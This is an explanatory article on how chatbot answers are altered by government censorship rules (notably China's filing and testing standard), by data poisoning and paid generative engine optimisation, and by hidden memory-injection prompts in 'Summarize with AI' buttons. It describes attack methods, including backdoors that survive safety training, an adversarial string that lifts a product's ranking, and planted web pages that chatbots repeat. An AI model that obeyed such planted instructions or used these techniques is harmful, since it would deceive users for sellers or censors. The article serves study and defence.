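# Government pressure on AI chatbots, and attempts by others to tamper with their answers

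## How a chatbot's answer can be altered

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek answer questions in ordinary language using a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The developer is the company that trains the model and usually also runs the chatbot. Because so many people now ask chatbots questions, the answers matter to governments that dislike criticism, propagandists, and businesses that want to be recommended. Some of them pressure the developer, while others try to influence the text that the model learns from or looks up. An attacker could also break into the system and change it directly.

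### Why answers are worth influencing

A handful of companies reach a very large audience through their chatbots. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, and its search-like queries came to about a fifth of Google's volume. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) takes these figures from the newsletter Big Technology, which attributes them to ChatGPT's product lead, Adam Fry. One developer's decision can therefore change what hundreds of millions of people read. It can also affect other products that use the same model, such as a bank's customer service tool or a small firm's writing app. Both examples come from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

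A chatbot gives one answer, whereas a search engine offers a page of links for the reader to choose from. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey across dozens of countries, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search. Most of that gap exists because only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all, but these figures suggest that roughly half of those who do rarely open the sources. So far, 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call it their main source. A third of chatbot news users ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, so a slanted answer can also affect how they judge what they read elsewhere.

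Changes to a chatbot's answers also leave no trace. Old copies survive when a newspaper rewrites an article, but a chatbot composes each answer afresh, for one person, in wording that varies between attempts, so someone who gets a slanted reply has nothing to compare it with. Asking the chatbot for its reasons is little help. The Oversight Board found that some models refused to write a protest flyer on the ground that they never criticise world leaders, then wrote the same flyer about a different leader. The Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model behaved as it did.

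### One question, six stages

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether Taiwan is an independent country.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, completed long before anyone types the question. In it, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, much of it gathered from the web. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that make it up. If the collection holds far more text calling Taiwan a province of China than text calling it a country, or the reverse, that balance can carry over into the answer. The developer can change the balance by filtering documents out. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare the points at which a developer can steer a model and place this one among the most demanding, because it requires control of the whole training process and enormous computing power. It also has the deepest effect, since a model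 cannot supply a fact that was missing from its pretraining unless someone adds it later.

Outsiders can also influence this stage, because they write the web pages that end up in the training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that a government which controls its press also shapes the training text available in its language, perhaps unintentionally. Outsiders can also tamper deliberately. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how propaganda they add to ordinary websites can end up in the training data.

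Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights towards answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers replace many of the human ratings with written guidelines. Whoever picks the raters or writes the guidelines therefore influences whether the model responds to the Taiwan question with a plain answer, a survey of positions, an official formula or a refusal. Post-training costs far less than pretraining and its effects are shallower. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a good example because it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and retrain it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how researchers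 retrained R1 on factual answers to questions it had avoided, and got versions that refused less and reasoned about as well as before.

Along with the user's question, the model receives a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the operator (the company running the chatbot, often its developer) that users normally do not see. Adding a sentence there about how to describe Taiwan would take effect in every new conversation at once, and it would require no training run and hardly any skill.

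Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or documents while answering and give them to the model to use. Anyone who can publish a page that a chatbot's search will find could therefore influence what it says. The answer may follow a ministry's website, an encyclopedia or a propaganda site, depending on what ranks well that day.

A separate program may check the user's question, or the model's reply before it is shown, and block or replace whatever it classifies as unacceptable. These filters are part of a particular service rather than the model. R1's censorship is partly in its weights and partly in filters that DeepSeek added to its own service, so a copy running elsewhere keeps only the censorship in the weights. Cloud companies that rent out models also add filters, and the Oversight Board had to switch off Google's and Microsoft's to test the models themselves.

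Last, the app decides how to present the answer, including whether to list sources, whether to mention that a law blocked something, and which follow-up questions to suggest. These choices can affect what users learn. In an experiment described below, a news item and a few suggested topics on the home page helped almost double the share of users who heard about a given policy.

| Stage | Who can change it | Users reached | How long it lasts | Could a user notice? |
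|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer; anyone whose text enters the collection | Everyone using the model, in any product | Until the developer trains a new model on different text | Hardly, except by comparing languages or rival chatbots |
| Post-training | Developer; for open-weight models, anyone retraining a copy | Everyone using that version | Until further training | A refusal is plain to see, a slant is not |
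| System prompt | Operator; an employee or intruder with access | Everyone using that chatbot | Until someone edits it again, which takes minutes | Seldom, unless the change is clumsy |
| Retrieval | Anyone who publishes pages the chatbot fetches; operator | People who ask about that topic | As long as the page stays up and ranks well | Yes, if the chatbot lists its sources and the user opens them |
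| Output filter | Operator or cloud host | Users of that service, or of one country | Until the operator changes it | Often, but not who ordered it |
| Display | Maker of the app | Users of that app | Until the next update | What appears, but not what is missing |

### Three routes

Pressuring the developer is the most powerful way to alter a chatbot's answers, because the developer controls or influences every stage in the table. A government can pass a law, withhold a licence or attach conditions to a contract. It can also pressure the company informally, which Americans call jawboning when the aim is to change speech that the government could not lawfully order changed. Unlike formal pressure, a phone call to an executive may leave no documents. It makes little difference to the user whether the developer gave in to someone else or acted on its owner's opinions, and Ball and Hackemann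 count both governments and developers among the possible culprits.

People can influence what a model reads, during pretraining or retrieval, without the developer's cooperation and possibly without its knowledge. Placing material in training data or retrieved sources to change what a model says is called data poisoning. The aim may be a broad slant or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Experiments have found that backdoors can survive later safety training. Two related practices are LLM grooming, which is publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it, and generative engine optimisation, which is changing web content so that chatbots cite or recommend it more often. Generative engine optimisation is now a paid trade. Much of it is ordinary marketing, and where it becomes poisoning is a matter of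 judgement. All of these practices are easier in a data void, a topic on which few reliable sources exist, so that unreliable ones dominate what the chatbot finds.

Unauthorised access means that an intruder, or an employee acting without permission, changes the system from inside. The system prompt is the obvious target because it is plain text and changes to it take effect immediately. Altering the weights would be much harder because it requires access to the model files, computing power and the skill to retrain a model without breaking it.

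### How far a chatbot can shift opinion

Altering an answer is one thing and altering somebody's mind is another. Two large experiments measured the second, and their results look very different.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with British adults, which collected 76,977 responses. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a fixed position. The conversations averaged about seven turns and nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, their opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's assigned position than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

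Their comparison of methods is relevant to tampering because the most effective ones were under the developer's control. Giving the model personal details about the user added less than a point. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. The team also trained a scoring model to choose the most persuasive of a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of GPT-4o, so a group with modest means could use the method too. Checkers rated 19% of all the claims as inaccurate, and nearly 30% in the set-ups that persuaded best. Yet telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product of making many claims and contributed little to the persuasion. A follow-up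 by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also found sizeable effects on behaviour, counting people as having signed only if they completed every step of the signing process.

These findings describe the effects of persuasive conversations that researchers arranged and paid people to take part in. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would sit through such a discussion unprompted.

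Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot on two commercial models and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, they instructed one group's chatbot, through its system prompt, to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everybody), but only in passing and where it fitted the conversation. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

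The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would correspond to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, and 40% never did, even after the researchers added the news item and suggested topics mentioned above. Rarity cannot fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on those who did receive the argument was still only 0.068, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings also received more of the argument, but their views shifted no further. A passing remark is probably just not very persuasive.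 The sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading than the control group did, and its members were less willing to recommend it. They still trusted it as much as the control group did and used it as often. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot changes fewer minds when people think it is politically biased.

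It is debatable how reassuring this is. Velez and colleagues tested one little-discussed policy, with a deliberately restrained instruction in the system prompt, on people who knew they were in a study. They acknowledge that post-training for persuasion, or slanted sources, might have a larger effect. But the effect could be even smaller in ordinary life, because they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and picked a subject on which opinions should move easily. They also cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, according to which only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

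The larger gap is that both experiments studied a chatbot arguing for a position. A censor or poisoner usually doesn't need the chatbot to raise a subject, because people will get the altered answer when they ask about it. They may then not learn that an event took place, or may believe a false report of one, and neither experiment measured this harm. Half a percent of conversations is also a large number when a single chatbot has over a billion users.

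### Telling censorship from caution, error and bias

A bad answer is not in itself evidence that someone tampered with it. Ball and Hackemann use dictionary definitions, in which censorship is an authority keeping ideas from the public because of their content, and manipulation is influencing people to one's own advantage, often without their knowledge. Both require somebody who wants the result. The technique used does not reveal that intent, since the same training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can stop it from discussing a massacre. They propose calling an intervention misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see it nor appeal against it. This settles the extreme cases but, as they admit, leaves plenty of room for argument about less clear ones, such as hate speech.

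Patterns across many answers are more informative than any single answer. Ordinary errors should favour a government in some answers and disfavour it in others, and a cautious safety policy should treat similar requests the same way, whoever they concern. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines. When the Oversight Board asked for material justifying or satirising violence against leaders, the ten models refused 94% of requests about countries with free speech and 92% of those about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, which suggests a general rule about violence. For protest flyers and satirical poems, they refused 14% of requests about the first group and 34% about the second, which looks less like a general rule. The models differed widely, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%, the even pattern one would expect from caution,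 while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%.

Even a lopsided pattern does not establish intent. The Board says it cannot tell whether the gap came from training data, post-training, deliberate restriction or some mixture. Not every test finds a gap. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which used different prompts, reports that the country in question had no effect on refusals. Waight and colleagues' account of state media also shows how a model can favour a government even though nobody at the developer intended it and the government was concerned only with its own newspapers.

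An audit, a systematic test of a model or its developer for biased or altered answers, can establish that the answers lean a certain way. If the model is open-weight, the audit can also show which part of the lean comes from the weights and which from the company's filters. Identifying who wanted the lean requires other evidence, such as a published rule, a leaked system prompt or an admission by the company.

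## Businesses that try to get chatbots to recommend them

Businesses have a motive to change a chatbot's answers because someone who asks for, say, a good accounting program gets only a few names. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a shopper may never consider a brand that is missing from the answer, even one that would suit them. Because the same request can bring different brands in a different order the next time, a seller can only improve its odds of being named, and can't hold first place the way it might on a page of search results.

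### From a research paper to an industry

Companies have long paid for search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of getting web pages to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimisation got its name from *GEO* (2023), in which Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages and measured how prominently the pages featured in AI search engines' answers. Their methods raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, though the effect depended on the subject. The changes that worked included adding citations, statistics and authoritative references, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026).

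The 40% figure, like the results of most later experiments, doesn't account for whether a real chatbot would fetch the page at all. Researchers usually give the model a fixed set of pages and change the wording of one, which isolates the effect of the wording but skips the fetching stage.

Firms sell this service anyway. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, searched for them between January 2025 and March 2026 and found 13, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-speaking one. Advertised entry prices ran from $280 a year to $2,500 a month, and one firm claimed more than 800 clients. Most offered to track how often AI answers mentioned a client and to write or rewrite its web pages. Some also offered to place posts about the client on other people's sites. These are the sellers' own descriptions. Apart from one purchase described below,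 Liu and colleagues did not check whether the services work.

### Where editing becomes deception

Wanting to change a chatbot's answer doesn't make a practice deceptive, since every business that writes a clear product page hopes to influence what people read about it. One way to separate deceptive practices from legitimate ones is by technique. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes rewriting that makes good content more visible from adversarial inputs such as prompt injection, which is text that acts as a command to the model instead of as information for a reader.

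Google offers advice to website owners who want to appear in its AI answers, but it treats attempts to deceive users or manipulate those answers as spam. It published a guide for these owners in May 2026 (Google, 2026). On the same day, it clarified that its spam rules cover AI answers too, which extended existing rules without adding new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google's examples of spam include text that visitors can't see, pages that look different to a search engine than to a person, and masses of pages that offer readers nothing. Offending sites may drop in the rankings or disappear from the results.

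Companies commonly publish "ten best" lists on their own websites with themselves in first place, a practice that is harder to classify. A visitor who notices whose site it is will discount the ranking, but a chatbot may mislead people by repeating the same ranking without that context, as though it came from a neutral reviewer.

Even when an AI answer cites a page on which a company ranks itself first, it often doesn't recommend that company. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ray, a search consultant, checked 100 queries about business software. She found that 83% of the Google AI answers citing such pages left the self-ranked brand out of their recommendations. Rijo also notes that Ray has a commercial interest in the subject, since consultancies like hers sell help to sites that Google has penalised.

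In its guide, Google tells site owners that many supposed tricks for AI search don't work, that they don't need to write differently for AI, and that fake mentions on other sites help less than people think. Google has a reason to discourage manipulation, so its advice needs checking against experiments.

### Experiments on product rankings

*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports an early demonstration. The researchers asked Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, to recommend an affordable coffee machine from a list of ten invented ones. The model almost never recommended a machine costing $199. The researchers then used a program to find a string of text, mostly gibberish to a human reader, that would move this machine to the top of the recommendations when added to its product description. With the text in place, the machine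 was the first recommendation in most of 200 runs.

The trick worked less reliably when Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the order of the products. The text then improved the machine's rank in about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. For an $89 machine that usually came second, shuffling left the text about as likely to hurt its rank as to help it. The text was more reliable when they prepared it on shuffled lists. They also assumed that the chatbot would always fetch the product's page, and they used a model whose weights they could inspect.

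Later work suggests that sellers hardly need gibberish. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), researchers identified the kinds of writing AI search engines favoured and rewrote pages to match. This worked better than adversarial methods and did not make the answers less useful. *E-GEO* (2025) describes similar tests for online shopping, on five AI engines. A program that repeatedly revised its own rewriting instructions did much better than fifteen methods devised by hand, and it arrived at much the same strategy for different products and engines. When the researchers added a short clause to the engine's instructions flagging questionable content, blatant manipulation began to hurt a product more than it helped, and the program's rewrites became more like ordinary persuasive prose. A developer can apparently remove much of the reward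 for crude tricks by adding a sentence or so, but must still decide how much polished sales language should count.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports three experiments on three commercial models. When products looked identical, the models recommended only well-known brands. That advantage disappeared when the descriptions contained any sign of quality, and the products' features then explained 82% of the variation in ranking. Marketing language that cited an authority's endorsement could also end the big brands' advantage, and it helped a product as much as a real improvement of 0.17 rating points.

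The third experiment gives the best indication of where the trade may go. A brand that adopted the endorsement language gained 0.802 on the researchers' measure, but the gain shrank to 0.007 once every brand did the same. Brands that did not use it got no recommendations. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand does better by using the language whatever the others do, but they gain almost nothing if they all use it, while the firms selling the service would still be paid.

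### A false page and a live chatbot

Those experiments used models in controlled settings, but in February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested the public products. He published a page on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of its search page copied his text almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim.

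Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later asked the same question, Google's overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT dismissed the claim as coming from a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page.

It is unclear how much the companies had fixed. Articles explaining the hoax were online by then, and a chatbot that fetched them could have given correct answers without any change by its developer. Germain had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer at Scientific American looked them up during the recording, Google's overview presented them as real.

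Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page naming herself champion at a later contest, but the chatbot she tested kept naming Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. Repetition may therefore make a chatbot more likely to retrieve a claim, even when the page repeating it debunks it, though one failed attempt is weak evidence.

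Nobody else had written about hot dog eating among journalists, which made it a perfect data void. Germain's commercial examples matter more. According to Gizmodo, he found AI answers that repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and about companies selling gold for retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the companies that ranked highly.

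Liu and colleagues tested the same weakness systematically on ten chatbots and AI search services, six Chinese and four American. They asked each service a fixed set of questions and recorded 17,211 citations. Each service's 20 most-cited websites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations, and many of those sites let ordinary people post. The team tried 22 such publishing platforms and found 15 where a new user could open an account and post with at most moderate difficulty.

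Next they published articles about things they had invented and checked whether the services cited the articles and whether the answers repeated a distinctive phrase or number planted in them. Within a week, eight of the ten services cited an invented concept. Once a service had started citing it, 62.9% of its answers on the subject included a citation and 32.2% repeated a planted detail. In another test with ten other invented topics, nine surfaced on at least one service, and 28.8% of all answers contained planted details.

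Articles about products did much worse. Only three services cited an article about an invented product within the week. Once they had begun, 36.4% of their answers cited it, but only 4.7% repeated its distinctive claims. An opinion on a widely discussed subject did about as badly, with 18.8% of answers citing it and 3.5% repeating its claims. These counts may miss some influence, since an article can sway a recommendation even if the answer doesn't repeat its wording. Still, they suggest that it is far easier to influence answers on a subject no one else has written about than on one that many people have, and most shopping questions are of the second kind.

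Where an article appeared also mattered. A single post on a site that the services already favoured surfaced sooner than a matching post elsewhere, and 40 posts on a website the researchers ran themselves earned no citation within a week. Germain succeeded on his own site, but he had no competition, while the researchers' posts competed with a matching article on a favoured site. The researchers deleted the articles after eleven days, but several services kept citing them for at least some of the next four days.

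Finally, the team paid a firm $14 to post about a scientific imaging technique that does not exist. Working from the team's description, the firm put 13 posts on five Chinese websites within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competing sources, so it doesn't establish how often such services succeed. It does show that a seller or propagandist needs little money or skill to try.

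### Hidden instructions in "summarise" buttons

Besides planting pages to influence the answer everyone gets to one question, businesses can tamper with one person's chatbot and affect its answers to many later questions. Many chatbots now have a memory, which keeps facts about the user and their preferences from one conversation to the next. If a seller can write to that memory, the chatbot will treat the seller's wishes as the user's own.

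Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to get chatbots to recommend them. The button opened the visitor's chatbot with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary, but it also told the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In the most aggressive examples, companies tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising copy in the chatbot's memory.

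Microsoft's researchers looked at links sent by email over 60 days and found 50 different examples of the method from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. They came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. Free tools made the method about as easy as installing a website plug-in.

This is deception by any of the tests above, because the user doesn't know that the instruction exists. It is unclear how much harm it did, because Microsoft counted attempts but gave no figures for how many people clicked or how many recommendations changed as a result. It reported that the effect varied between chatbots and over time. It said that its own assistant, Copilot, blocks known patterns of this kind and separates the user's instructions from outside content, and that in several cases it could no longer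 reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Users can also look through their chatbot's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Microsoft sells security software and its post promotes some of it, so the 50 examples are better evidence than its more alarming scenarios, such as a business ruined by poisoned investment advice, which are best read as hypotheticals.

### Advertising inside chatbots

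A seller can also pay the developer openly. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial that began on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults in the United States on the free version or the low-cost Go plan. More expensive plans carry no ads. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and in May it announced plans to expand to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

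OpenAI describes its main safeguard as "answer independence", meaning that ChatGPT writes its answer according to what is most helpful to the user. A separate process picks an ad by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. The ad is labelled "sponsored" and appears separately from the answer. When OpenAI first announced its plans in January, it intended to put ads below the answer, according to MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

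OpenAI also does not show ads in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, not the chats. In March the company reported that the trial had not affected its measures of users' trust, but it published no figures.

Users can check an ad's label and position, but not whether the answer is independent of advertising, which depends on how OpenAI trains and instructs the model. An outsider could test part of this by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing the brands ChatGPT names. OpenAI's promise also covers only money paid to OpenAI. A company can still pay somebody else to plant posts for the chatbot to find, including on the health topics where OpenAI doesn't allow ads.

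Companies that run chatbots also have a commercial interest in the answers. Liu and colleagues found that Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, took 24.4% of its citations from websites that Baidu owns or is closely tied to, nearly 14 times those sites' share on the other services. For ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, the equivalent figures were 25.9% and 13.5 times. The companies may deliberately favor their own sites, or their search indexes may cover those sites best.

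### What a seller could gain

The following example is illustrative, with invented inputs except where a source is named. Suppose that people ask chatbots 200,000 questions a month about a type of product. A seller manages to alter 25% of the answers in its favour, 2% of the people who read those answers change their choice, and each change earns the seller $40. The monthly gain is

200,000 × 0.25 × 0.02 × $40 = $40,000.

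The four inputs multiply, so halving any one of them halves the result.

| Illustrative case | Questions a month | Answers altered | Users who change their choice | Earned per change | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200,000 | 25% | 2% | $40 | $40,000 |
| Fewer answers altered | 200,000 | 4.7% | 2% | $40 | $7,520 |
| Fewer users persuaded | 200,000 | 25% | 0.5% | $40 | $10,000 |
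| Both of these | 200,000 | 4.7% | 0.5% | $40 | $1,880 |
| Obscure product | 2,000 | 25% | 2% | $40 | $400 |
| Obscure but expensive service | 5,000 | 25% | 2% | $1,000 | $25,000 |

The starting figure of 25% is close to what Liu and colleagues measured for invented topics that nobody else had written about. The 4.7% is their result for an invented product, and it is on the high side because it covers only the three services that cited the product within the first week. The 2% is the weakest input, since none of the experiments above measured how many shoppers buy something different because of an altered answer.

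At the highest entry price in Liu and colleagues' survey, $2,500 a month, the starting case leaves a profit of $37,500, and the seller would break even by altering 1.6% of answers. The case that combines both cautious assumptions loses $620 a month. In the last row of the table, a handful of extra customers pays for the whole campaign, which helps to explain why clinics and investment firms appear so often among the examples.

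Competition could erase most of this gain. If every brand joined in and the gain shrank in the same proportion as in *Incumbent Advantage*, $40,000 would become about $350. The seller might keep paying even then, for fear of disappearing from the answers.

The seller also risks being caught. Suppose it earns $300,000 a month from customers who find it through Google, and a spam penalty would halve that for three months, a loss of $450,000. In the starting case, manipulation pays as long as the chance of a penalty stays below about 8% a month. With only 4.7% of answers altered, the threshold falls to about 1%. Manipulation would therefore be a poor bet for an established company with a lot of search traffic, unless it felt sure it wouldn't be noticed.

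A new company with hardly any search traffic has much less to lose. A seller that hires someone to post on other people's websites also takes less risk, since a penalty might fall on the posts rather than the seller's own site. The accounts that published the $14 posts had earlier written about unrelated businesses. Liu and colleagues suggest that such sudden changes of subject, along with near-identical posts appearing close together, could help platforms spot a campaign. They haven't tested how well that would work, and they warn that nobody can tell from a single page whether someone paid for it.

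## China's approval rules and its chatbots

The Chinese government can act on developers directly, whereas sellers have to plant text and hope that a chatbot finds it. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must meet official requirements for the chatbot's training data, answers and refusals. Researchers who tested Chinese models have found extensive political censorship, but it is harder to establish how much of it these rules caused.

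### The rules and the reasons given for them

China's main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government bodies issued in July 2023. It took effect on 15 August. It covers anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

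Under Article 4, services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national values. They must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, and covers discrimination, privacy and copyright. A developer that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can require the developer to explain where its training data came from and how its staff labelled it. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and a crime can lead to prosecution. If a foreign chatbot breaks the rules, the internet regulator can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it.

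The government says it wants to promote the "healthy development" of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. Much of the text serves these aims, including the clauses on personal data and on children who use chatbots too much.

The political clauses are the contested part of the rules. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) object that officials and courts interpret terms such as "social order" broadly, giving them wide discretion over what to punish. Both work for a free-speech organisation, and their own ranking of six jurisdictions put China last for protecting expression in AI. They also point to a conflict between the rules' call for truthful and objective training data and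 their ban on content that harms China's image, which could cover an accurate report of a massacre.

### Filing before release

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The developer files through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office completes the filing. If a company builds an app on a model that somebody else has already filed, it registers the app with the local office instead. The app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

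By 31 October 2026, developers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives 611 and 306 for November 2025, and describes the step as compulsory before a public launch. In about a year, then, services doubled and apps tripled. The rules evidently don't stop companies from launching chatbots in large numbers, but the notice lists only completed filings, so it doesn't show how many other applicants failed or gave up.

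China has since added other AI rules without replacing this system. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a general clause on AI ethics and risk monitoring, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Rules for companion chatbots took effect in July 2026, but Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that they exclude services that only answer questions.

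### What the national standard tests

The Measures give little detail on how a developer can show that its model complies. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from February 2024, supplied the details. A national standard has since built on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. The standard supports the filing process and cites the many new cybersecurity risks created by generative AI as its rationale. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud division and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

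The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, data supplier or public dataset, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains almost any of the listed risks, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the data again with the same limit, then filters what remains using keyword lists, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human checks. Because the limit applies to whole sources, it could exclude even the sports pages of a foreign news site that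 reports heavily on Chinese dissidents. Developers may use foreign data, which here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, in a ratio the standard doesn't specify.

To test the model's answers, assessors need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. They also need two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The standard calls for monthly updates to all three.

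| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
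| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest samples, a model passes the refusal tests if it refuses at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. These thresholds come from an appendix of reference methods. The main text says only that a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to elicit illegal content, and should answer everything else.

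The permitted questions must cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that refused every question that mentioned China would therefore fail. It has to discuss the political system without producing anything on the list of risks, and the safest way to do that is to repeat the official account.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter blocks or changes it. A developer therefore can't rely on filters alone to pass the test. It has to build much of the required behaviour into the model's weights, so that behaviour also affects anyone who later downloads them.

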